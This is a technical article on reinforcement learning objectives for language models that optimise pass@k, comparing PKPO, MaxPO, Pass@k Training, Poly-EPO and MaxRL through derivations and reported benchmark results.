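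The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and parts of it conflict. The proofs assume that every strategy has some chance of solving every problem, which contradicts exclusive specialisation, though Liu also gives a weaker version that allows small chances. For simulations without fine coverage, he reports no crossings in 400 cases in the main text but a 15% crossing rate in the appendix.

Liu's claims in the abstract go well beyond his theorem. He says that removing the crossover eliminates the entire gain in pass@1. He proves this only under the stricter requirement that no problem get worse at all, and the 60/40 example has a gain in pass@1 with no crossover. He also says that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but his setup rules out learning new skills by assumption. It keeps every q_xj fixed, so training can change how often the language model uses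 a strategy but not how well it carries it out.

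## How can a model be trained for pass@k directly?

The losses at large k appeared in models trained for pass@1 or something close to it. Researchers can instead make pass@k the training objective. For one prompt, the chain rule gives the gradient:

∇[1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × ∇p

Since ∇p is the pass@1 gradient for the same prompt, the pass@k gradient has the same direction on each prompt and differs only in size. The multiplier is the slope that Bayesian Boundary Gating, the method designed to prevent overtraining, also uses to weight problems.

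| p | Multiplier, k = 1 | Multiplier, k = 4 | Multiplier, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.99 | 60.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.88 | 34.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.004 | practically 0 |

With k = 4, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gets nearly eight times the weight of one it solves half the time. With k = 64, even a prompt it solves 10% of the time gets almost no weight, because its pass@64 is already 99.9%.

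The multiplier is at most k, and ∇p shrinks as p approaches zero. Training for pass@k therefore does little for a prompt that the model solves once in a million samples. It also doesn't reward variety for its own sake, since pass@k depends only on p.

### Pass@K Policy Optimization

Because p is unknown during training, the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from a group of rollouts. Putting the observed success rate c/n into the multiplier gives a biased estimate, as it did for pass@k itself. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives an unbiased estimate for any k up to the group size n. The method, PKPO, transforms the group's rewards and then passes them to an ordinary policy gradient algorithm.

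Suppose c of the n rollouts are correct. PKPO considers every possible set of k rollouts and gives a set a score of 1 if it contains at least one correct rollout. The new reward of a rollout is the average score of the sets that include it, multiplied by k/n:

- correct rollout: k/n
- wrong rollout: (k/n) × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)]

The fraction in the second line is the share of possible sets of k − 1 other rollouts that contain no correct rollout. A rollout's reward excludes sets of k rollouts that don't include it, because their scores don't depend on it and would add only noise to its part of the gradient.

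This estimate is unbiased. If one rollout changes from wrong to correct while the other n − 1 stay fixed, its reward rises by k/n times the share of companion sets with no correct rollout. The expected value of that share is (1 − p)^(k − 1), so each rollout contributes (k/n)(1 − p)^(k − 1) × ∇p on average, and the n contributions add up to the pass@k gradient.

The table shows the rewards for n = 8 and k = 4.

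| Correct rollouts | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Gap | Gap in pass@1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.286 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.443 | 0.057 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.486 | 0.014 | 0.125 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.125 |

In the first row, each wrong rollout is grouped with three of the other seven rollouts, and six of those seven are wrong. Of the C(7, 3) = 35 ways to choose the three, C(6, 3) = 20 include only wrong rollouts, so the reward is 0.5 × (1 − 20/35) = 0.214. With five correct rollouts, only three are wrong, so every set of four contains a success.

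Wrong rollouts receive positive rewards, but the average update depends on the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong rollouts. If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward is zero, so PKPO, like GRPO, provides no training signal from that group, whatever the value of k. PKPO can give a rare success more weight only after one has been sampled.

An unbiased estimate of pass@k also requires a group of at least k rollouts, so training for pass@64 without bias requires at least 64. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate exists for smaller groups. A group of n rollouts allows unbiased estimates only of polynomials in p of degree n or less, and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which has degree k.

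A biased alternative avoids this limit. Thrampoulidis and colleagues explain that Mahdavi and colleagues multiply the usual advantages by (1 − c/n)^(k − 1), where c of the n rollouts are correct. This works for any k, and the factor shrinks smoothly as c grows instead of reaching zero early. With five of eight rollouts correct and k = 4, the factor is 0.053.

### From whole groups to subsets

The idea of maximising the best of several samples is older than PKPO. In 2023, Koyamada and colleagues derived a policy gradient for it as a way to make a model explore. In 2024, Chow and colleagues developed a method of fine-tuning language models for best-of-N sampling, which has the same objective as pass@k when the verifier selects the sample. Walder and Karkhanis class this method as a variational approximation, which optimises a more tractable stand-in for the true objective.

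The immediate predecessor of PKPO is *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Yunhao Tang and colleagues. They treat the whole group of rollouts as one set, so n = k. A rollout's advantage is the set's score minus the score the set would have without that rollout. This difference is 1 if the rollout is the only correct one in its group and 0 otherwise. A group with two correct rollouts therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, which makes the estimate noisy.

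Walder and Karkhanis apply the same subtraction to every set of k within a larger group and take the average. A wrong rollout then gets an advantage of zero, and a correct one gets the share of all sets in which it is the only success:

C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k)

For n = 8 and k = 4, this is 0.500 with one correct rollout, 0.286 with two, 0.143 with three, 0.057 with four and 0.014 with five. These values differ from the gaps in the earlier table, but both versions estimate the same gradient without bias. The subtraction removes much of the noise. In the first version, a group with five correct rollouts gives all eight a reward of 0.5, so the update pushes up the probability of even the wrong ones. Walder and Karkhanis used the second version in their experiments on language models.

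### Results with PKPO

Their experiments used groups of 16 rollouts and three random seeds. For mathematics, they trained and tested on separate parts of the MATH dataset. For code, they trained on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and tested on HumanEval. They also used an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles about inferring a rule from examples, and held back a fifth of it for testing. The table compares PKPO with training the same model for pass@1. The paper doesn't publish scores from before reinforcement learning, so readers can measure the effect of the objective but not the total effect of training.

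| Model and task | pass@1, trained for pass@1 | pass@1, PKPO with k = 8 | pass@16, trained for pass@1 | pass@16, PKPO with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, HumanEval | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B, HumanEval | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
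| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On mathematics and code, PKPO gained 5 to 11 points at k = 16 and lost 1.5 to 4 points at k = 1. As the theory predicts, for every model tested on these tasks, the best pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 came from the run trained for that same k. Walder and Karkhanis also trained one model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. It ended with a higher pass@k than the pass@1 run at every k above 1, with no loss at k = 1.

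Some of the scores are noisy. For the Llama model trained for pass@1, pass@2 on HumanEval is only 0.07 points above pass@1, but pass@4 is 1.77 points above pass@2. Each extra sample adds, on average, no more than the one before it, so the true gain from two to four samples can be at most twice the true gain from one to two. The pass@k gains still follow a consistent pattern across models and tasks.

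On ARC-AGI-1, PKPO improved pass@1 as well as pass@k. When the Gemma model was trained for pass@1, learning stalled, and the model found a correct answer at least once during training for 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% under PKPO with k = 8. Walder and Karkhanis attribute the improvement to better exploration.

The gradient formula doesn't fully explain such a large difference. If p is close to zero on every puzzle, the multiplier is close to k on all of them, so the pass@k gradient is nearly the pass@1 gradient times a constant. The two runs also used different baselines. The pass@1 run subtracted the average reward of the other rollouts, which pushes wrong answers down, while PKPO leaves wrong answers alone when rewards are pass or fail. Larger updates or the different baseline may have contributed to the gain.

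The estimator matters too. Yunhao Tang and colleagues' method optimizes the same kind of objective, with k = 16, but raised the Gemma model's pass@16 on the puzzles to only 10.2%. A bonus for keeping the model's outputs unpredictable raised pass@16 to 8.9%.

### Max@k for graded rewards

A program that passes nine of ten unit tests is better than one that passes none, but pass@k counts both as failures. For rewards with more than two values, Walder and Karkhanis replace pass@k with max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. The two are identical if every reward is 0 or 1.

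To estimate max@k from n samples, sort the rewards from lowest to highest. The reward in position i is the highest in C(i − 1, k − 1) of the sets of size k, so the estimate is

sum over i of [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] × (i-th lowest reward)

Suppose four programs pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of their tests, and k = 2. The weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the estimate of max@2 is 0.70.

A program's advantage depends on how much it improves on the programs it is paired with. The third program beats the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.3, and it adds nothing to a pair with the fourth, so its advantage is (0.5 + 0.3)/6 = 0.13. The fourth program gets (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5)/6 = 0.38, and the second gets 0.03. Without the fourth program, the best of the partly working programs would still provide a signal. Walder and Karkhanis used the fraction of tests passed as the reward in their code experiments.

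Maximising max@k also makes riskier behaviour worthwhile. In one of their toy problems, the model draws a number from a normal distribution and controls only its mean. The reward is the number squared if it lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. With one sample, the best mean is a safe distance below 1. As k grows, the best mean moves closer to 1, because more samples can overshoot as long as one lands just below 1.

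### A better baseline

PKPO's advantages in this version are never negative, because adding a rollout to a set cannot lower the set's maximum. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, point out that this leaves avoidable noise in the gradient. The gradient estimate is correct on average, but the advantages do not average to zero, so part of every update merely makes the sampled outputs more likely.

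The usual remedy is to subtract the average advantage of the other rollouts from each rollout's advantage. This introduces a bias here, because the other rollouts' advantages depend on comparisons with that rollout. Takashiro and colleagues therefore recalculate the others' advantages without it. They call this a leave-two-out baseline, because each recalculation leaves out both the rollout receiving the baseline and the one whose advantage is being recalculated.

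The result, called MaxPO, has a simple form. Let u be the average score of the sets of k that include a given rollout, and v the average score of the sets of k that exclude it. The advantage of the rollout is

u − v

A rollout's advantage is positive if the sets of k rollouts that include it do better than the sets that exclude it, and the advantages in a group always add up to zero. A set that excludes a rollout needs k others from the group of n, so k can be at most n − 1.

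Takashiro and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices whose exact gradient they could calculate. As they averaged more data, the error kept shrinking with the leave-two-out baseline but levelled off with the ordinary one, which confirms that the ordinary baseline is biased. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with k = 2 and compared MaxPO with PKPO on five mathematics benchmarks. MaxPO improved average pass@256 by 2.4% on the Llama model and 5.2% on the Qwen model. GRPO remained competitive at very small k, but MaxPO did better at moderate and large k.

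By the end of training on the Llama model, gradient variance was 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO. This figure is a proxy for the true variance, based on the optimiser's running averages.

### Reshaping the advantages of GRPO

Zhipeng Chen, Qin and colleagues took a different route in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They did not differentiate pass@k. Instead, they kept GRPO and changed its advantages. Their method standardises the scores of sets of k rollouts, as GRPO does with single rewards, and gives each rollout the average result for the sets that include it. In the notation of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, with R for the estimated pass@k of the group, the advantages are

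- correct rollout: √((1 − R) / R)
- wrong rollout: −[c / (n − c)] × √((1 − R) / R)

If one of eight rollouts is correct and k = 4, R is 0.5, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1/7.

This turns out to be closely related to MaxPO. A given rollout belongs to a share k/n of all the sets, so the average score of all the sets is

R = (k/n) × u + (1 − k/n) × v

Subtracting R from u therefore gives (1 − k/n)(u − v), which is MaxPO's advantage times a constant. Takashiro and colleagues show that Pass@k Training differs from MaxPO only by this constant and the division by the standard deviation. The same holds for Bagirov and colleagues' 2025 max@k method, if one subtracts the mean from its rewards.

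The table gives the weights for correct and wrong rollouts when n = 8 and k = 4. The MaxPO values include the factor k/n from its update.

| Correct rollouts | PKPO, as used in the experiments | MaxPO | Pass@k Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.500 / 0 | +0.500 / −0.071 | +1.000 / −0.143 |
| 2 | +0.286 / 0 | +0.214 / −0.071 | +0.522 / −0.174 |
| 4 | +0.057 / 0 | +0.014 / −0.014 | +0.120 / −0.120 |
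| 5 | +0.014 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Within a group, MaxPO and Pass@k Training weight the rollouts in the same proportions, but they differ in how much each prompt counts. When the number of correct rollouts rises from one to four, the weight of each correct rollout falls by a factor of 35 in MaxPO and about 8 in Pass@k Training. The drop is smaller in Pass@k Training because it divides by the standard deviation, which also falls as nearly all the sets succeed.

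### One family of objectives

Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that reshaping advantages and differentiating an objective are two ways of describing the same thing. Suppose an update gives a total weight of w₊ to the average gradient of the correct rollouts' log-probabilities and −w₋ to that of the wrong ones. In a very large group, the first average approaches ∇p / p and the second −∇p / (1 − p). The whole update then approaches

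[w₊ / p + w₋ / (1 − p)] × ∇p

The bracket depends only on p, so it is the slope of some function F(p), and the update increases F. For GRPO, both weights are √(p(1 − p)), so the bracket is 1 / √(p(1 − p)). This is the slope of 2 arcsin(√p), which is where the GRPO objective given earlier comes from. For Pass@k Training, the same calculation gives (2/k) arcsin(√pass@k), so Pass@k Training applies GRPO's transformation to pass@k instead of to p.

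Conversely, one can choose any increasing function F and set the advantage of each rollout to F′(c/n) × (r − c/n), where F′ is the slope of F. This takes about one line of code in an existing GRPO program. The table shows the slopes for k = 4. Only the ratios within a row matter, because multiplying the whole row by a constant acts like changing the learning rate.

| Method | Function maximised on each prompt | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
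|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin(√p) | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Direct pass@4 | 1 − (1 − p)^4 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Pass@k Training | ½ arcsin(√pass@4) | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

GRPO already gives hard prompts extra weight, but it also gives a prompt with p = 0.9 more weight than one with p = 0.5. Both pass@k methods remove most of the weight from easy prompts, and direct optimisation removes nearly all of it. Every function in the table is highest at p = 1, so a model that always solved every prompt would be optimal under all the methods. The methods differ in which prompts they improve first, and in which they allow to get worse when improving one prompt harms another.

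This equivalence holds for large groups and for training that makes one update per batch of rollouts. With eight or sixteen rollouts, estimates of the same objective can behave differently, as the comparison between PKPO and MaxPO shows.

The equivalence also helps interpret a mixed version of Pass@k Training. Chen, Qin and colleagues worried that pass@k advantages would discard too much of the signal from easier prompts, so they combined these advantages with ordinary GRPO advantages, weighting the pass@k part by c/n. This gives the pass@k part the most weight on easy prompts, where it is almost zero. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that with 16 rollouts and k of 6 or more, the mixture is almost the same as multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − c/n. They call this simpler rule Skew-R and note that the developers of Kimi 1.5 had used an equivalent rule to set how often each training problem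 appeared.

They compared the three on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on MATH problems with eight rollouts per prompt. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23. As with PKPO, the reference is another trained model, not the model before training.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.3% | 49.6% | 72.5% |
| Mixed Pass@k Training, k = 4 | 20.5% | 49.5% | 73.3% |
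| Skew-R | 20.5% | 48.4% | 74.4% |

These differences are too small to rank the methods. At k = 256, the mixed version's whole advantage over GRPO comes from one extra AMC23 problem. Skew-R solved three more problems than GRPO on two of the competitions and one fewer on the third. Training lasted only 40 steps, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

### Poly-EPO and objectives for sets of outputs

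All of these methods treat two correct outputs as interchangeable, even if one solves the problem in a new way. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) builds on set reinforcement learning, which scores a set of outputs as a whole, so the score can depend on how the outputs relate to each other. The algorithm samples a group of rollouts, scores the sets it can form from them and subtracts the average score from each. A rollout's advantage is the average of these differences over the sets that include it. If a set scores 1 when it contains a correct rollout, this is pass@k training again, with the advantage u − R.

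Poly-EPO uses a different score:

score = (share of correct outputs) × (number of distinct methods / size of the set)

A second language model groups the rollouts by their method of reasoning. The scores for sets of two compare with pass@2 as follows.

| Set | pass@2 score | Poly-EPO score |
|---|---|---|
| both correct, different methods | 1 | 1 |
| both correct, same method | 1 | 0.5 |
| one correct, different methods | 1 | 0.5 |
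| one correct, same method | 1 | 0.25 |
| both wrong | 0 | 0 |

Since the two parts are multiplied, a set of varied but wrong answers scores zero. More common methods add a bonus for variety to the reward, which requires choosing the size of the bonus. Orney and colleagues argue that a fixed bonus also becomes less effective as the model improves, because a wrong answer then falls further below the average reward.

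Their objective can favour a wrong answer over a correct one. Suppose three of four rollouts are correct and use the same method, while the fourth is wrong and uses another. Among the sets of three, the all-correct set scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.333, and the three sets that include the wrong rollout each score 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.444. The average over the four sets is 0.417, so the wrong rollout gets an advantage of +0.028 and each correct one gets −0.009. Pass@3 would give all four an advantage of zero, since every set of three contains a success.

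Orney and colleagues intend this effect because a new approach may fail at first, and a model that drops it immediately never learns to use it well. But the score does not reflect whether a failed approach is promising, so the method relies on some new approaches eventually producing correct answers. It also relies on the judge to recognise real differences between approaches.

The Poly-EPO experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt, and tested it on six benchmarks, including the 2025 and 2026 AIME. The paper reports that Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20% and that its advantage grew with k. The base model overtook GRPO at k as low as 32, and it also overtook a version of GRPO with a diversity bonus that used the same judge as Poly-EPO.

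During training, the number of distinct methods among GRPO's correct answers began to fall after about 200 steps, while Poly-EPO's rose steadily. This measure favours Poly-EPO, because the judge that counted the methods also helped to set its rewards. Without using the judge, Orney and colleagues also measured how early sampled solutions to the same problem diverged, and Poly-EPO's diverged much earlier in the text than GRPO's. These early differences may be in wording rather than method, but majority voting also worked at least as well with Poly-EPO's more varied answers as with GRPO's.

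The experiments did not include a model trained for pass@k itself, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding different methods and how much of it PKPO or Pass@k Training would have achieved by shifting weight to harder prompts.

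## What does training for pass@k cost?

Training for pass@k usually lowers accuracy on a single attempt, as in the PKPO experiments on mathematics and code. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k should not be a training objective. Yu accepts it as a diagnostic, since a low pass@1 with a high pass@k means that the model can reach correct solutions but gives them little probability.

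### Yu's objections

On any one prompt, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k − 1), so the two point in the same direction. Yu concludes from this that pass@k offers "no distinct optimization signal". That doesn't follow, because training averages over many prompts and the multiplier varies between them, so the two averaged gradients can point in different directions.

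Yu also objects that pass@k provides no signal when the model never samples a success, which is when the signal is most needed. That is true, but pass@1 training has the same problem. When successes are rare but do occur, training for pass@8 gives each one about eight times the weight that pass@1 training does, so pass@k is the better objective in that case.

A stronger objection is that the signal also vanishes when the model nearly always succeeds. With k = 8, a prompt that the model solves half the time gets one sixteenth of the weight it has in pass@1 training, and a prompt it solves 90% of the time gets less than a millionth. A user who sees only one answer would notice the difference between 50% and 90%, but training for pass@8 does almost nothing to raise the success rate from one to the other.

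Yu also proves a theorem about "exploration vanishing". Suppose a problem has two kinds of correct solution, one that the model already finds and one that it samples with probability below ε. A batch of k samples has at most about a kε chance of including the second kind, so most updates reinforce only the first. As the first kind's probability approaches 1, the gap between pass@k and pass@1 shrinks to zero.

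The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because the gap between pass@1 and pass@k closes when pass@1 catches up and both are near 1. Losing the second kind of solution does no harm on that problem. It could do harm on other problems that need the same method, but the theorem does not cover those. The proof also assumes that every sample is correct. Yu cites an experimental finding that models with more concentrated outputs have worse pass@k, but in the theorem pass@k rises as the outputs concentrate.

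Yu considers the k samples wasted computation once pass@1 and pass@k converge. But GRPO already samples a group for every prompt, and PKPO uses the same rollouts, so training for pass@k requires no extra sampling unless k is larger than the usual group.

Yu ran no experiments. The strongest remaining objection is that training for pass@k loses signal on prompts the model can already solve, which matters more when prompts compete.

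### How pass@k training can lower pass@1

Training for pass@k can reduce pass@1, even though a small step that raises pass@k on any single prompt also raises pass@1 on that prompt. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute this to what they call prompt interference. Prompts share the model's parameters, so improving the model's performance on one prompt can harm its performance on another.

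A model with one adjustable parameter and two prompts is enough to show the effect. Suppose p is 0.8 on the easy prompt and 0.1 on the hard one. Raising the parameter by 0.01 adds 0.01 to p on the easy prompt and takes 0.002 off p on the hard one. The gradients on the two prompts are then 1 and −0.2, and the averages are

- pass@1: (1 × 1 − 1 × 0.2) / 2 = +0.40
- pass@8: (0.0001 × 1 − 3.83 × 0.2) / 2 = −0.38

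where 0.0001 and 3.83 are the values of 8(1 − p)^7 for the two prompts. Training for pass@1 raises the parameter and training for pass@8 lowers it. The table shows the effect of moving it by 0.05 each way.

| | p, easy prompt | p, hard prompt | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.785 |
| After a step for pass@1 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.470 | 0.765 |
| After a step for pass@8 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.430 | 0.803 |

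The same conflict makes pass@1 training lower pass@8 here, so the drop in pass@k at large k under ordinary RLVR and the drop in pass@1 under pass@k training can have the same cause.

Whether the objectives conflict depends on k. In this example, the pass@2 gradient is +0.02, which has the same sign as the pass@1 gradient, while the pass@3 gradient is −0.18.

For many prompts and parameters, Barakat and colleagues give each prompt an agreement score a, the dot product of its own gradient with the average pass@1 gradient. A prompt has a negative score if improving it tends to lower average pass@1. The dot product of the two average gradients is then

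∇pass@k · ∇pass@1 = average over prompts of [k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × a]

If the inner product of the pass@k and pass@1 gradients is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient lowers pass@1. At k = 1 the inner product cannot be negative, because it is the squared length of the pass@1 gradient. For larger k it becomes negative if prompts with a low p have negative scores and outweigh the rest. If every prompt with a negative score is harder than every other prompt, the objectives conflict at every k above some threshold, and the threshold falls as the share of prompts with negative scores grows. If no prompt has a negative score, the objectives never conflict.

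### Evidence for prompt interference

Barakat and colleagues measured agreement scores for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using problems from MATH. They kept 86 problems that the 8-billion-parameter model solved less than 10% of the time and 464 that it solved more than 85% of the time. The hard problems mostly had negative scores and the easy ones positive scores. The average score was positive when all problems counted equally and negative under the pass@k weights. The result was the same for the 7-billion-parameter model, with 29 hard problems and 627 easy ones.

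This shows that the conflict can occur, but not how common it is. The filter removed every problem of medium difficulty, and the gradients covered only the models' final hidden layer.

A training experiment provides better evidence. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500, with 32 samples per problem. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column is the cosine of the angle between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

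| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by 2.4 points and raised pass@8 by 1.65, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 points. Unlike in the PKPO comparison, the baseline here is the model before training, so training made its single attempts worse than they were at the start.

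The results of this run may not generalise far. The model already solved 70% of the problems on one attempt, so the pass@8 objective gave most problems almost no weight and did little to stop the model from getting worse at them. Training also changed only about 2.6 million added parameters, which may have made it harder to improve on one problem without affecting others. Without a comparison run trained for pass@1, we can't tell how much accuracy a different objective would have gained.

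The theory also predicts little conflict when p is low on every prompt, because the average gradients of pass@1 and pass@k then point in nearly the same direction. This fits the results on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where PKPO improved pass@1 as well.

### Problems the model almost never solves

The main reason to train for pass@k is to solve hard problems, so the loss at k = 1 might be acceptable if the model learned to solve more of them. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *POPE*, using PKPO's rewards with several values of k on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Compared with ordinary training, raising k lowered both the average reward and the share of problems the model could solve within eight attempts.

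The model could occasionally solve these problems before training. Its pass@1 on them was 0.57%, and 128 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. At 0.57%, a group of eight rollouts contains a correct one about 4.5% of the time, which was enough for ordinary GRPO to start learning.

Qu and colleagues give two explanations. The first is Yu's point that pass@k training cannot reinforce a success the model never samples. The second is that pass@k training rewards wrong rollouts and so narrows the gap between right and wrong ones. But the gap narrows only when enough rollouts are correct. In a group of eight with k = 4, PKPO widens the gap if one or two are correct and narrows it if three or more are. The narrowing therefore slows learning on problems the model has begun to solve, which explains the lower average reward better than it explains the fall in problems solved.

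Group size could also have contributed. Most training in the paper used eight rollouts per problem. If the pass@k runs did too, then at k = 8 a single success would give all eight rollouts the same reward, and subtracting the group average would leave no signal. The result is a reason for caution about using this version of PKPO on very hard problems, but it may not apply to the versions with a better baseline.

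Their own method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), makes successes more frequent. It takes a human-written solution and finds the shortest opening passage from which the model can reach the right answer at least once. Training then mixes the original problem with a version that includes this passage and an instruction to continue from it. The model learns only from its own continuations, not by imitating the human text. The table shows results on the hard training problems, without hints.

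| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| GRPO, hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO, hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| POPE, hard problems | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| POPE, hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Adding easy problems to GRPO training cut pass@1 on hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%, so interference between prompts can be severe in ordinary training too. POPE avoided most of this loss, but it needs a written solution to each hard problem.

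### Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning

Direct pass@k training requires choosing one k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines all values of k instead. Its method, MaxRL, aims to maximise the average of log p, which is the standard objective when a model learns from labelled examples and p is the probability of the correct label.

The link to pass@k comes from the series log(1 − u) = −(u + u²/2 + u³/3 + …). Setting u = 1 − p gives

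log p = −sum over k of (1 − p)^k / k

Each (1 − p)^k equals 1 − pass@k, so taking gradients of both sides gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. MaxRL keeps the first T. Since ∇pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × ∇p, the factor k cancels and leaves a geometric series:

[1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(T − 1)] × ∇p = [(1 − (1 − p)^T) / p] × ∇p

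The multiplier is pass@T divided by p. It is close to T for a very hard prompt and never falls below 1, as the table shows for T = 16.

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@16 | 13.8 | 3.3 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| MaxRL, T = 16 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| log p | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

MaxRL gives hard prompts about as much weight as pass@16 does but still gives weight to easy ones, which answers Yu's objection about prompts the model can already solve. Interference is still possible, because MaxRL gives hard prompts more weight than pass@1 does.

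REINFORCE sums the gradients of log π(y|x) over the correct rollouts and divides by the total number of rollouts, N. MaxRL divides by the number of correct rollouts instead. When a group of N rollouts contains at least one success, the expected value of this average is ∇log p, or ∇p / p. This happens with probability pass@N, so the overall expected value is pass@N × ∇p / p, which is the MaxRL gradient with T = N. More rollouts therefore bring the MaxRL objective closer to log p, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

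With a baseline, the advantage of a rollout is

(reward − group mean) / group mean

MaxRL differs from GRPO only in dividing by the mean instead of the standard deviation. If one of 16 rollouts is correct, it gets +15 and the others get −1. If eight are correct, they get +1 and the others get −1. The practical version skips groups with no correct rollout, which makes T equal to N − 1, so MaxRL, too, learns nothing from problems it never solves.

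Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and tested them on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at k = 1. At larger k, it improved on both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same pass@k as GRPO.

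Over 50 epochs of training a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, GRPO improved faster at first, but MaxRL overtook it in pass@1 after about 30 epochs. MaxRL also kept pass@k above the base model's for much of the training. In a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with 16 rollouts per maze had higher pass@k at every k tested than GRPO with 128.

These results suggest that training can raise pass@k without lowering pass@1. However, the comparisons with GRPO do not show that mixing many values of k is better than training for one well-chosen k. The largest language model tested had 4 billion parameters, and the method applies only to pass-or-fail rewards.

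Giving rare successes more weight also amplifies the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the model cannot solve a problem, but one of its 16 wrong answers passes the check. MaxRL gives that answer 15 times the weight it gives a correct answer to a problem the model solves half the time, while GRPO gives it about 4 times the weight. Direct pass@k training has the same weakness as MaxRL, so both need a more reliable verifier than pass@1 training does.

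### When the cost is worth paying

One way to reduce the loss in pass@1 is to begin with a large k and finish with k = 1. Walder and Karkhanis's run that switched from k = 8 to k = 1 lost no performance at k = 1 and stayed ahead at every larger k. The multipliers may explain why. Early in training, p is low on most prompts, so the two objectives largely agree and the larger k mainly boosts rare successes. After the switch, a prompt with p = 0.5 gets 16 times its previous weight, which lets the model become reliable on what it has learned to solve.

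That was a single run with one model. The final phase is also ordinary pass@1 training, which can reduce pass@k if it continues too long. MaxRL makes a similar shift without a schedule, because its multiplier on each prompt falls towards 1 as p rises.

Supporters of pass@k training also reply that some systems generate several candidate solutions, test them and return one that passes. If pass@1 falls, these systems need only some extra computation. Barakat and colleagues make this argument but point out that for many systems, repeated attempts are impractical or there is no reliable verifier for every prompt.

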